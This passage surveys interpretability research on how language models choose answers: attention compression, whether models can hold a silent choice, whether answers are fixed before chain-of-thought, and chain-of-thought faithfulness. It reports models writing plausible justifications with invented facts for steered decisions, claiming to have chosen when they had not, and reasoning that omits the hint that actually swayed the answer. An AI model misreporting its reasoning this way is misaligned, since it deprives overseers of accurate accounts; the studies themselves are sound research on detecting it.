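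The mean is the average activation over all positions in the prompt, and the outer average runs over all the numbers in an activation. Eliasof summarized each map by its *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. Four equally important patterns give an effective rank of 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the variation and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

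In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum and then rose. In the late layers, the maps linked the question to the options, and the options to each other, in ways that varied with the type of question. Eliasof therefore describes the process as "compress-then-compare". In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about 11% of the way through the network, but a readout of the preferred option was most accurate at about 74%. Unlike the order in which top tokens settle, this pattern was absent before training.

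His own control makes the word "compare" questionable. He gave three models the same questions and options, but told them either to select an answer or just to inspect the text. The compressed layers overlapped almost perfectly under the two instructions (0.996 out of 1), and the differences in the late layers were too small to distinguish from zero. The late pattern may therefore simply reflect that the options are related texts. It does depend on the content of the options, since replacing them with placeholders of similar length weakened it. But in another test, duplicating a wrong option could make the models much less accurate while the summary of the late pattern hardly changed.

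Eliasof also tested whether an option's representation affects the model's preference. He replaced one option with another of the same length, ran the model, and copied only that option's activations into a run on the original prompt. In the compressed region, this made the replacement the model's top choice in 9.87% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 18%. Later layers therefore use the content of an option's activations when they score it. However, this works much like editing the option in the prompt, which doesn't change how the model chooses between options.

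### Two stages or gradual sharpening

The table applies the three criteria for calling generation and selection separate to these results.

| Result | Different information | Separate change | Separate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing cities without repetition | Partly | Not shown | Not examined |
| Labelling reviews from examples | Yes | Only in calculated scores | Not examined |
| Sorting with one attention layer | Not shown | Not shown | Possible, but untested |
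| Sorting with two attention layers | Partly | Yes | Yes, with the second layer's attention off |
| Choosing to repeat or switch | Yes | Probably, in one pair of prompts | Not examined |
| Late patterns among options | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Top tokens settling in order | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The sorting networks that need both attention layers come closest to meeting all three criteria, but they are tiny, and their first layer supplies a range to search instead of a list of candidates. Among the full-sized language models, the best evidence for two stages comes from the task of listing cities, where a single forward pass raises an answer's score and then lowers it because of something else in the text.

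That is enough to reject the third premise as a general claim, since a network can do more than sharpen its first ranking. But lowering Beijing's score because it is already in the list doesn't require judging which city is better. The choice between Shanghai and Guangzhou, or between soccer and tennis, is different because both options are still acceptable. Gradual sharpening remains the simplest explanation for such choices, with the sampler making the final pick when the scores don't clearly favor one option.

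## Whether a model can hold a silent choice

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to pick rock, paper or scissors without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has chosen. To hold a silent choice, the model has to settle on one option, write something else, and still have the same option when the user asks for it. The earlier experiments did not test this, because the model was about to write its answer.

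*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) uses this example to argue that current models can't hold a silent choice. If the model has really chosen, one of the three words should have nearly all the probability when the user asks which it chose. If all three are still likely, random sampling picks the word only then, and the model's earlier claim to have chosen was false.

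### The argument from the visible text

Their argument has four steps:

1. The text so far completely determines the model's activations, so the same text always produces the same activations.
2. The only randomness is in the draw of each token, and every drawn token becomes part of the text.
3. A hidden choice is information that affects the output but that the visible text does not determine.
4. The activations therefore can't contain a hidden choice.

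They express this as the mutual information between the activations and the next output, for someone who already knows the text:

I(activations; next output | text so far) = 0

The value is zero because anyone with the text and the network could recompute the activations.

Jahrens and Martinetz also argue that a model trained to predict all the people who might have written "I have chosen one" should spread its probability over "rock", "paper" and "scissors", because different writers had different words in mind. This argument is weaker for chat assistants, whose further training often concentrates the probability on one answer, as Jang and colleagues found.

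### A choice that the text determines

The formula gives zero even for a model that does hold a choice. Suppose a model always settles on "paper" when it reads this exact conversation, stores "paper" in its activations at the word "chosen", and uses it in every later reply. The mutual information is still zero because the text determines the choice. The formula therefore rules out only a choice that varies while the text stays the same.

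Such a choice could differ between conversations because the model draws the words of its acknowledgement at random. "Got it" might lead to paper and "Okay" to rock, and the user would have no practical way to tell which one the model had chosen.

Jahrens and Martinetz require a choice to involve randomness, to distinguish it from a reflex or a fixed preference. That seems too strict, since someone who always opens with rock in rock-paper-scissors has still chosen rock before revealing it. A better requirement is that a choice the model already holds should stay the same when the question is reworded. This requirement is implied by their reply to another objection, that fixing the random seed would determine the model's choice in advance. They reply that changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" might still change the answer.

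Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a related impossibility result in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a Hangman board shows "_ a t", and both "cat" and "bat" fit the guesses so far. If the player guesses C, the correct reply is yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "bat". A model whose only input is the conversation has the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

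The proof has the same gap. A model that always uses "cat" could reply correctly throughout without revealing the word. This would meet both of the paper's conditions, because the replies would be consistent with a fixed secret and the conversation would leave other words possible. The proof shows only that a model can't stay consistent with a secret that varies independently of the text. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models hold a choice that the text determines.

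### Asking separate copies for the number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) devised a test that works even if the choice varies between conversations. The user tells the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and a fixed acknowledgement that it has done so follows. The user then asks "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on in separate copies of the conversation, with 200 trials for each number.

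If the model has already picked a number and answers honestly, it says yes to 7 exactly as often as it has picked 7. The same is true of every other number, and the chances of having picked each one must total 1:

yes rate for 1 + yes rate for 2 + … + yes rate for 10 = 1

Now suppose the model answers yes to 7 in 20% of trials, to 3 in 6%, to 8 in 4%, and never to the other numbers. The rates sum to 0.3, so 2,000 trials, with 200 for each number, would produce 60 yes answers. A model that held a number would produce about 200. In most conversations, this model would deny every number from 1 to 10.

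Of the 17 models that Huang and colleagues tested, 11 had sums below 0.05.

| Models | Sum of yes rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini, o4-mini, QwQ-32B, two Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B | Below 0.05 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.195 |

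The paper gives o1-mini's sum as −0.005, which must be an error because rates can't be negative.

A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model held a number, since a model that says yes to each number 10% of the time would get the same total. The August version of GPT-4o probably came close to 1 by coincidence. When the researchers changed the range, its sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. Changing the temperature had much less effect.

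A sum near 0 is more informative, but it could also mean that the model holds a number and wrongly answers "no" when asked about it. Huang and colleagues suggest that models treat each question as a guess that is unlikely to be right, so "no" is the most plausible reply. This explains why the sum falls sharply for long ranges, but not why it was also 0 when there were only two numbers.

When models did say yes, they most often said it to 7. The August version of GPT-4o confirmed 7 in 60.5% of trials and 6, the next most common number, in 20%. People also favour 7 when they pick a number, so models may have learned this preference from human text. The other two versions of GPT-4o never confirmed any number, yet Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always names 7 when it has to name one. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions, but the contrast suggests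 that a model can have a strong tendency to name 7 without holding 7 and using it to answer other questions.

### Twenty questions without a fixed object

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggested that a chatbot choosing the object doesn't commit to one at the start. Every object that fits its answers so far remains possible, and they call this set of possibilities a *superposition*. If the user gives up and asks for the object, regenerating the reply sometimes produces a different object that also fits the answers.

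This describes the model's behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the network represents any of the objects internally. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody chooses an object beforehand and one emerges from the questions.

Regenerating a reply involves a new random draw, which could change the answer even if the model strongly favoured one object. *There is no one there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids this by setting the temperature to zero. Mistral's model replied that it had picked a number from 1 to 100, and the conversation was then continued from that point in two ways, with different questions. The model's first answer put the number above fifty in one continuation and at fifty or below in the other. The post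 reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.6. The text before the question was identical, so the activations there should have been too, apart from small rounding differences that can occur on commercial servers. If those activations contained a number, the model didn't use it for at least one of the answers.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's supposed choice through whole games. They gave the model a numbered list of ten candidates and told it to pick one secretly. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy for the number of its pick, while the original game continued without that question. The *drift rate* is the share of turns on which the reported pick changed.

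| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

GPT-4o's pick changed at least once in every game, but the researchers' automated check found no contradictions in its answers. Consistent answers are no evidence of a fixed choice, because a model can switch from a polar bear to a panda without contradicting itself if every answer so far fits both.

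Luo and colleagues call the reported pick the model's internal belief, but they measured it by asking the model for a new answer, not by examining activations. The results show that whatever the model represented at the start didn't control its later reports. The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those in its first report. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the pick still changed at least once in 95% of games.

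Contradictions are a less reliable sign that a model holds no choice. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to secretly pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. Only 13.5% of games were free of contradictions. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable object. But when they told the model its object at every step, the figure rose only to 21%, and adding the correct rankings of the objects raised it to 27.5%. Most of the contradictions must have another cause, perhaps mistakes in comparing the objects.

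### Readable before the answer, but not held from the start

These results are compatible with the J-lens readout of "Soccer" just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a sport, because that readout came after the request to name one. A model could claim to have chosen a sport without having settled on one, then settle on soccer when the user asks for the name. "Soccer" would then be readable just before the model wrote it.

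Activations can also carry unspoken content while a model writes about something else. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports that when researchers told models to think about a concept, the concept's representation rose above the baseline in every model they tested, including one with 270 million parameters. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports the same effect while the model wrote an unrelated sentence, though it was much weaker than in Anthropic's original experiment with Claude. In these experiments, however, the researchers named the concept, so the model had to keep it active but not choose it from several equally good options.

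Commenters on *There is no one there* point out that a model might fail the number game because it can't pick one of 100 numbers without sampling a token, or because it picks one but doesn't store it where later computation can use it. Attention in a given layer can't read what a later layer has computed at an earlier position. If the number appears only in a late layer, the model might be able to repeat it when asked but have too few layers left to work out whether it is, say, a multiple of three.

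The studies of number guessing and twenty questions tested only the models' replies. The missing experiment would apply the J-lens to the model's acknowledgement that it has chosen. If "paper" were readable at "I have chosen one", researchers could swap it for "rock" there and then ask both "what did you choose?" and "was it rock?" If both answers changed to match, the model would have been using a stored choice.

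### Choices in hidden reasoning

Reasoning models can write the choice down in their chain of thought, which the user often can't see. This helps only if the software keeps that text for the next turn. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning. It picked "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the user guessed A in the next turn, it replied that the word had no A, and its reasoning was now about "JUNGLE".

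They tested this systematically with open-weight models. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation and asked one copy to reveal the secret word. They used the other copies to ask whether each of five words that fitted the board, including the revealed one, was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed and hadn't leaked that word earlier. Each figure comes from 50 games.

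| Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept | Short private note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Keeping a model's earlier reasoning doesn't always help much. When the models instead played a patient with a secret illness, Qwen3-32B passed 12% of games without its earlier reasoning and 16% with it.

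Reasoning models such as o3-mini failed the number test, but this doesn't contradict these results. The acknowledgement was a fixed text, so the models had no turn in which to write a number down first. Success on a final question can be misleading for the same reason. Huang and colleagues also told models to think of four numbers and take them through a series of steps, which should leave two matching numbers. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials, but the earlier replies were scripted, so it could have picked the four numbers at the last question and worked through every step then.

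Commercial systems have started to keep more of this reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes conversations in which messages carry over from turn to turn but reasoning does not. Newer OpenAI documentation describes a setting that gives some models their available reasoning from earlier turns. According to OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, the setting works only with GPT-5.6 and later. With it, a model that writes down its choice should be able to keep that choice, although none of these studies tested the newer models.

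A model can keep its choice in text hidden from the user, but this doesn't show that activations alone could hold the choice. *There is no one there* calls using hidden text cheating. Some of its commenters reply that people may do much the same when they pick a number by saying it to themselves.

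## Answers settled before the written reasoning

Reasoning models often write hundreds of words before answering a simple yes-or-no question. Experiments from 2026 suggest that in some tasks the model has settled on its answer before the first word, and the text is only an argument for that answer, even though it reads as if the model were working it out. They also suggest that in other tasks the model needs the text to reach its answer.

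*Commitment* is the state in which one candidate will be the output unless something intervenes. Three claims about it are easy to confuse:

1. Someone who examines the activations can predict the final answer before the reasoning begins.
2. The model has already committed to that answer.
3. The written reasoning has no effect on the answer.

Being able to predict a model's answer before it writes its reasoning shows very little about whether it needs that reasoning. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the prompt determines both the reasoning and the answer. Anyone with a copy of the network could predict the answer by running it, but the model might still need every step to reach it. The reasoning can also matter when a model starts out with an answer, because the model can drop that answer if the reasoning points to another.

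### Whether to call a tool

Many assistants can call tools, outside programs such as a weather service or a search engine. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool. They recorded each model's activations just before the first reasoning token and trained a probe to predict from them whether the model would eventually call a tool.

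The probe's score is its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before the reasoning began, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on two sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases, though some of that agreement is due to chance because there are only two options.

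The researchers tested whether the models use this signal by steering them towards or away from calling a tool, along the direction that separates the two decisions. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 cases.

| Model and questions | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
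| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, although the lowest of these figures is 11%. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect is specific to tool calls.

The written reasoning usually supported the change. In one example, the user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues used two other language models to classify such changes. Their classifications matched for 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, both classified the reasoning as justifying the call with invented facts or intentions.

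This shows that a model can write a plausible case for a decision imposed on it. It is weaker evidence that the decision came before the reasoning, because the steering continued while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning played no part in the decision, turning it on should have made little difference. Reasoning makes the text longer, which gives the steering more positions to act on, and each biased sentence becomes input for the next. Steering therefore probably influences the decision partly through the written reasoning.

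### Yes-or-no questions with the reasoning removed

Removing the reasoning is a more direct way to test whether an answer depends on it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models don't have the extra training that reasoning models get. The paper uses *post-hoc reasoning* to mean reasoning that a model writes when its answer is already determined.

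The models answered four kinds of question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning in 50 correct answers per model and task with three dots, or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B differed considerably between tasks.

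| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

Across the five models, the probes were weakest on logic, where the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most on logic, which suggests that the models work out many of those answers while they write.

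On anachronisms, the probe was almost perfectly accurate and the model hardly needed its reasoning, yet misleading reasoning changed 70% of its answers. Cox and colleagues call such answers "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer early on but can still change it.

The sport questions show the risk of relying on probes. The probe's AUC was 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers, about as many as random guessing would. The unusual prompt format probably explains some of these changes, because the worked examples still contained reasoning. When the researchers removed it from the examples too, the model answered 77.8% of the questions correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, removing the reasoning changed no more than 20% of the answers.

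The researchers also steered the models along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This changed answers more often than steering by the same amount in a random direction. Sometimes a model made up a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it reasoned correctly and then contradicted itself. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

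Cox and colleagues regard these contradictions as evidence that steering changed the answer directly, not by changing the reasoning. But they acknowledge that, because they steered every token, including the answer itself, they may only have pushed the model towards one answer word at the end. Strong steering also damages reasoning in general. When the researchers had another model classify 200 of the changed answers, it classified 108 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

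The researchers then tried the same steering on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and it had barely more effect than random directions. This was true even for anachronisms, where a probe still reached an AUC above 0.9. They suspect that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model's answer depend more on what it writes, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for this. GPT-OSS-20B processes each token with only some of its components, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. Steering often changed the decisions of the two reasoning models they did steer.

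### Asking for the answer partway through

Another approach needs no access to activations. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends it, and made the model answer immediately. This gives a series of answers, such as C, C, B, C, D, D. The last change in this series is from C to D, and the reasoning after that change didn't alter the answer. The researchers can ignore brief flips, such as the single B, by counting only answers that persist for several sentences.

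Across four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on an average of only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results varied widely between tasks. The middle column of this table gives the range over five models, one of them tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Both columns count brief flips as changes.

| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes, Qwen3-4B |
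|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 0.2 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.9 |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 3.6 |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 8–31% | 7.2 |

These models largely decide on a tool early and explain the choice later, which fits the early signal that Esakkiraja and colleagues found for calling one. This pattern is a poor description of how they solve maths problems, where the answer usually changes several times.

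Even on those problems, about 43% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning came after the last change. On harder tests, including problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the share was between 32% and 67%. This later text may still be useful, since it may contain a check that would have changed a wrong answer. The last change can also be identified only after the reasoning ends, and any series of answers that changes at all has one, even if the answers vary at random.

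The researchers therefore trained a probe to decide when to stop, using only the information available at that point. With Qwen3-4B, it saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on the maths problems lowered accuracy by about 4%. This is better evidence that the model could do without much of the text, at least on questions like these.

### An exact definition of commitment

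A forced answer shows which option is ahead but not by how much. A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability will often give the same answer twice without being committed to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, propose a measure that accounts for the size of the lead. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to write five lines ending in a verdict of yes or no.

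At each token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model would be to continue with a "yes" verdict or a "no" verdict, adding up the different ways of wording each one:

δ = log probability of "yes" − log probability of "no"

A δ of 0 means that the two are equally likely. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the probability that the two share, and −2 means the same for "no". The model commits at the earliest token that meets three conditions:

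1. The leading answer is the one the model eventually gives.
2. δ is at least 2 or at most −2.
3. The other answer never takes the lead again before the verdict.

The following example uses invented values to show how the definition works. The numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the model's verdict, "no", becomes readable at token 43.

| Token | Share of "no" | δ | Is the model committed? |
|---|---|---|---|
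| 10 | 30% | 0.85 | No, "yes" leads |
| 20 | 90% | −2.20 | No, the lead changes later |
| 25 | 45% | 0.20 | No, "yes" leads |
| 30 | 80% | −1.39 | No, the lead is too small |
| 35 | 92% | −2.44 | Yes |
| 40 | 85% | −1.73 | Yes, "no" still leads |

If nothing between these tokens changes the result, the model commits at token 35, and its lead time is 43 − 35 = 8 tokens. The model looked just as committed at token 20, and the only evidence that it wasn't is that the leading candidate later changed.

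Across four versions of the task in the real experiments, the model committed to its verdict an average of 17 to 31 tokens before stating it. In the main version, it committed at about token 26 and stated the verdict at about token 43, so it had already written enough to do some of the calculation in the text. When asked instead which of two sums was larger, it typically committed within the first few tokens. It got 16% of those questions wrong, and in eight of the wrong cases it had committed to its wrong answer in advance, so commitment in this sense indicates which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

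Zhang and colleagues also identify a flaw in the simpler method of restarting the model from different points in its own text to see whether its answer changes. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the answer will always be the same, and getting "no" from every starting point would not be evidence that the model committed early. Measuring probabilities avoids this problem.

Their definition is still weaker than the ordinary idea of a settled answer. It requires only that the leading answer did not change in one particular text, so the answer might have changed if the text had gone differently. The researchers say that the rest of the text can still matter when the lead time is positive. When they steered the activations, δ moved slightly but the final answer rarely changed.

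### Predicting success from the difficulty of the problem

Some probes predict whether an answer will be right instead of what it will be. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing Before Saying*, using maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They chose the problems so that each model got half of them right with written reasoning, making guessing 50% accurate. Probes on the activations before the first generated token were 60% to 76.4% accurate.

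Much of the probe's signal comes from the question, probably because some questions are easier than others, so its accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models already had their answers. A separate classifier that read only the text of the prompt was 53.5% to 69.1% accurate, and the probe beat it by only about 2 to 7 percentage points on each set of problems.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.84.

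Now imagine a classifier that knows only whether a problem is easy or hard. Of the problems the model solved, 72.6% were easy, and of those it failed, 18.0% were easy. If the classifier ranks every easy problem above every hard one and ties count as half, its AUC is:

0.726 × 0.820 + ½ × (0.726 × 0.180 + 0.274 × 0.820) = 0.77

A classifier with no access to the model's activations would therefore achieve most of the increase in AUC from 0.5 to 0.84. David's probe had an AUC of 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. Some signal remains, but problems within each group also differ in difficulty. David also stopped the model after 512 tokens, so it could fail a problem simply because the solution was too long. A probe that detected which problems needed long solutions would then predict failure without detecting any answer.

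*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) has a similar problem. A probe on Qwen3-4B-Instruct's activations on the prompt predicted whether the model would solve a programming task, with an AUC of 0.881 over 444 tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, so it wasn't just measuring length. Di Cicco didn't make the same correction for difficulty, although the tasks were labelled easy, medium or hard.

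Even when early signs point to success, a model may still need to write out its reasoning. Afzal and colleagues had both models attempt the same problems without reasoning, and each model failed between 56% and 87% of the problems it had solved with reasoning. The highest figure is for Llama on a set of multiple-choice problems, where it got only 9.2% right without reasoning. If Llama had seen the options, that is worse than guessing, so the way the researchers asked for direct answers may have caused some of the failures.

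### From early prediction to idle reasoning

It is tempting to go straight from a successful probe to the conclusion that the reasoning is for show. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Before the reasoning begins, a probe can predict the final answer.
2. If a probe can predict the answer, the model has committed to it.
3. If the model has committed to an answer, its reasoning cannot change that answer.
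4. Reasoning that cannot change the answer does no work.

The probes support the premise that models settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning when the task involves tool calls, anachronisms or social norms. The support is much weaker for logic tasks, and numerical answers usually change during the reasoning.

Predicting a model's answer with a probe doesn't show that the model has committed to it, because a probe can pick up anything that tends to go with that answer. Cox and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to their probe directions and found words such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts like plausibility, not a stored answer. For example, a sentence about sport could seem implausible at first, making "no" a good prediction before the model has recalled which sport the player plays. This would explain how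 a probe can accurately predict answers that change when the reasoning is removed.

Misleading reasoning can change an answer that a model has already committed to. It overturned between 52% and 78% of anachronism answers, depending on the model, even though the probes for that task all had an AUC of at least 0.988. However, the researchers wrote the misleading text themselves, so the result doesn't show how often a model's own reasoning changes its answer. Such changes might be rare if the model seldom argues against its first answer.

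The last premise doesn't account for reasoning that works as a check. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, checks the result and finds it correct. The check didn't change this answer, but it would have caught a mistake. A single question therefore can't show whether checking is useful. Researchers would need to remove the checks over many questions and count the additional errors.

In some cases, the conclusion that the answer was settled before the written reasoning is still roughly right. On social norms, Gemma 2 9B was slightly more accurate without reasoning, removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers, and misleading reasoning changed only 18%. Most of the evidence here comes from the removal test, and the probe adds little. Reasoning can affect an answer and still leave out an important influence, so whether the text reports what influenced the answer is a separate question.

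### Single words that redirect the answer

If models always settled their answers in advance, it shouldn't matter much which of several likely words they wrote along the way. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* by looking for *forking tokens*, where a different but still likely choice leads to a very different outcome. They used GPT-3.5, now an old model.

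They had the model write one response and went through it token by token. At each position they substituted the likely alternatives, let the model finish the text many times from there, and recorded the final answers. They combined the results as follows:

chance of an answer at a position = sum over possible tokens of (chance of the token × chance of the answer after it)

In one illustration, a model is asked who the British head of state is, and it might begin by stating the current year. Suppose it writes "2021" with a probability of 40% and "2024" with 60%, then answers "Queen Elizabeth" 95% of the time after "2021" and 10% of the time after "2024". The chance of "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 44%, before the model samples the year, and either 95% or 10% afterward. The model wasn't committed to an answer before it wrote the year, and the random choice of year nearly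 determined which answer it gave.

In one example, the correct answer to a trivia question was the actress Robin Tunney, and she remained the most likely single answer for the first 33 tokens of the response. At the next token, the distribution over answers concentrated abruptly on Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Some of these shifts, or forks, occurred at words that seem to carry no information about the answer, such as "that" or "who", and even at punctuation marks.

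Newer results suggest that a word's importance depends on its position and the task. In the experiments that forced Gemma and Qwen models to begin their answers in different ways, the opening token made little difference to accuracy. That is an average over many questions, so the opening token may still have changed the answer to a few of them. Answers clearly change more later in the text. On numerical problems, Datta and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's forced answer changed about 14 times per problem at medium effort, or nearly 3 times after smoothing. These changes occurred along a single text, so they don't show whether a different word would have led to a different final answer.

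A probe's AUC summarizes many questions, so it can be high when most answers are stable, even if a minority depend on how a few forking tokens are sampled. Finding out whether a particular answer was settled requires resampling that answer.

### When a model needs to write

Almost all the evidence for early commitment comes from questions that offer the model a few options, such as yes or no, and reasoning seems to matter least for these questions. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six current models in various ways to answer without reasoning. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, a strict instruction to give only the answer lowered average accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose thinking mode can be switched off completely.

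Answering directly may hurt performance more than measured, because models followed the instruction to do so in only about 40% of replies. Switching off a model's thinking mode doesn't stop it from reasoning in its ordinary reply. With the mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of inference in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Comparisons between thinking on and off, such as the one for tool calls, may therefore compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

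Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same questions in different formats and found that models were more likely to answer directly when the prompt supplied possible answers. One likely reason is that the model then only has to select an answer. In an open-ended problem it must also generate one, which can take several steps that depend on each other. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of such steps won't fit into one pass unless the network uses a shortcut. A model that writes down an intermediate result can start the next pass from there.

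An experiment on a model's activations supports the view that models don't settle every answer before they start to write. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space, a part of the activations that often holds intermediate results, while a model solved maths problems. Performance held up far better when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can read it from the text instead of the J-space. Writing out the steps may also make each calculation easier, so that it relies less on the J-space to begin with. In either case, the model relies on the text for part of the calculation.

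## Whether written reasoning names the options that mattered

A model might compare tennis with rugby for two paragraphs and then answer "Soccer". Even if it needed that text to reach its answer, the text may not include what decided the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can give a wrong reason, for example that soccer is the best-known sport, when the model chose soccer because the user had mentioned a goalkeeper. It can also leave out an active influence, such as the goalkeeper, or an active option, such as basketball. If the text leaves out basketball, a reader can't learn from it why the model didn't answer "Basketball", even if everything in the text is true.

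*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of wrong reasons, post-hoc arguments and steps that look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can rarely list everything that influenced an answer, so they add an influence of their own and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

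1. The model answers a question as it stands and picks, for example, B.
2. Young asks it again with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model switches to D, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it stays with B or moves to C, the case drops out.
4. A second language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it relies on the hint.

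faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

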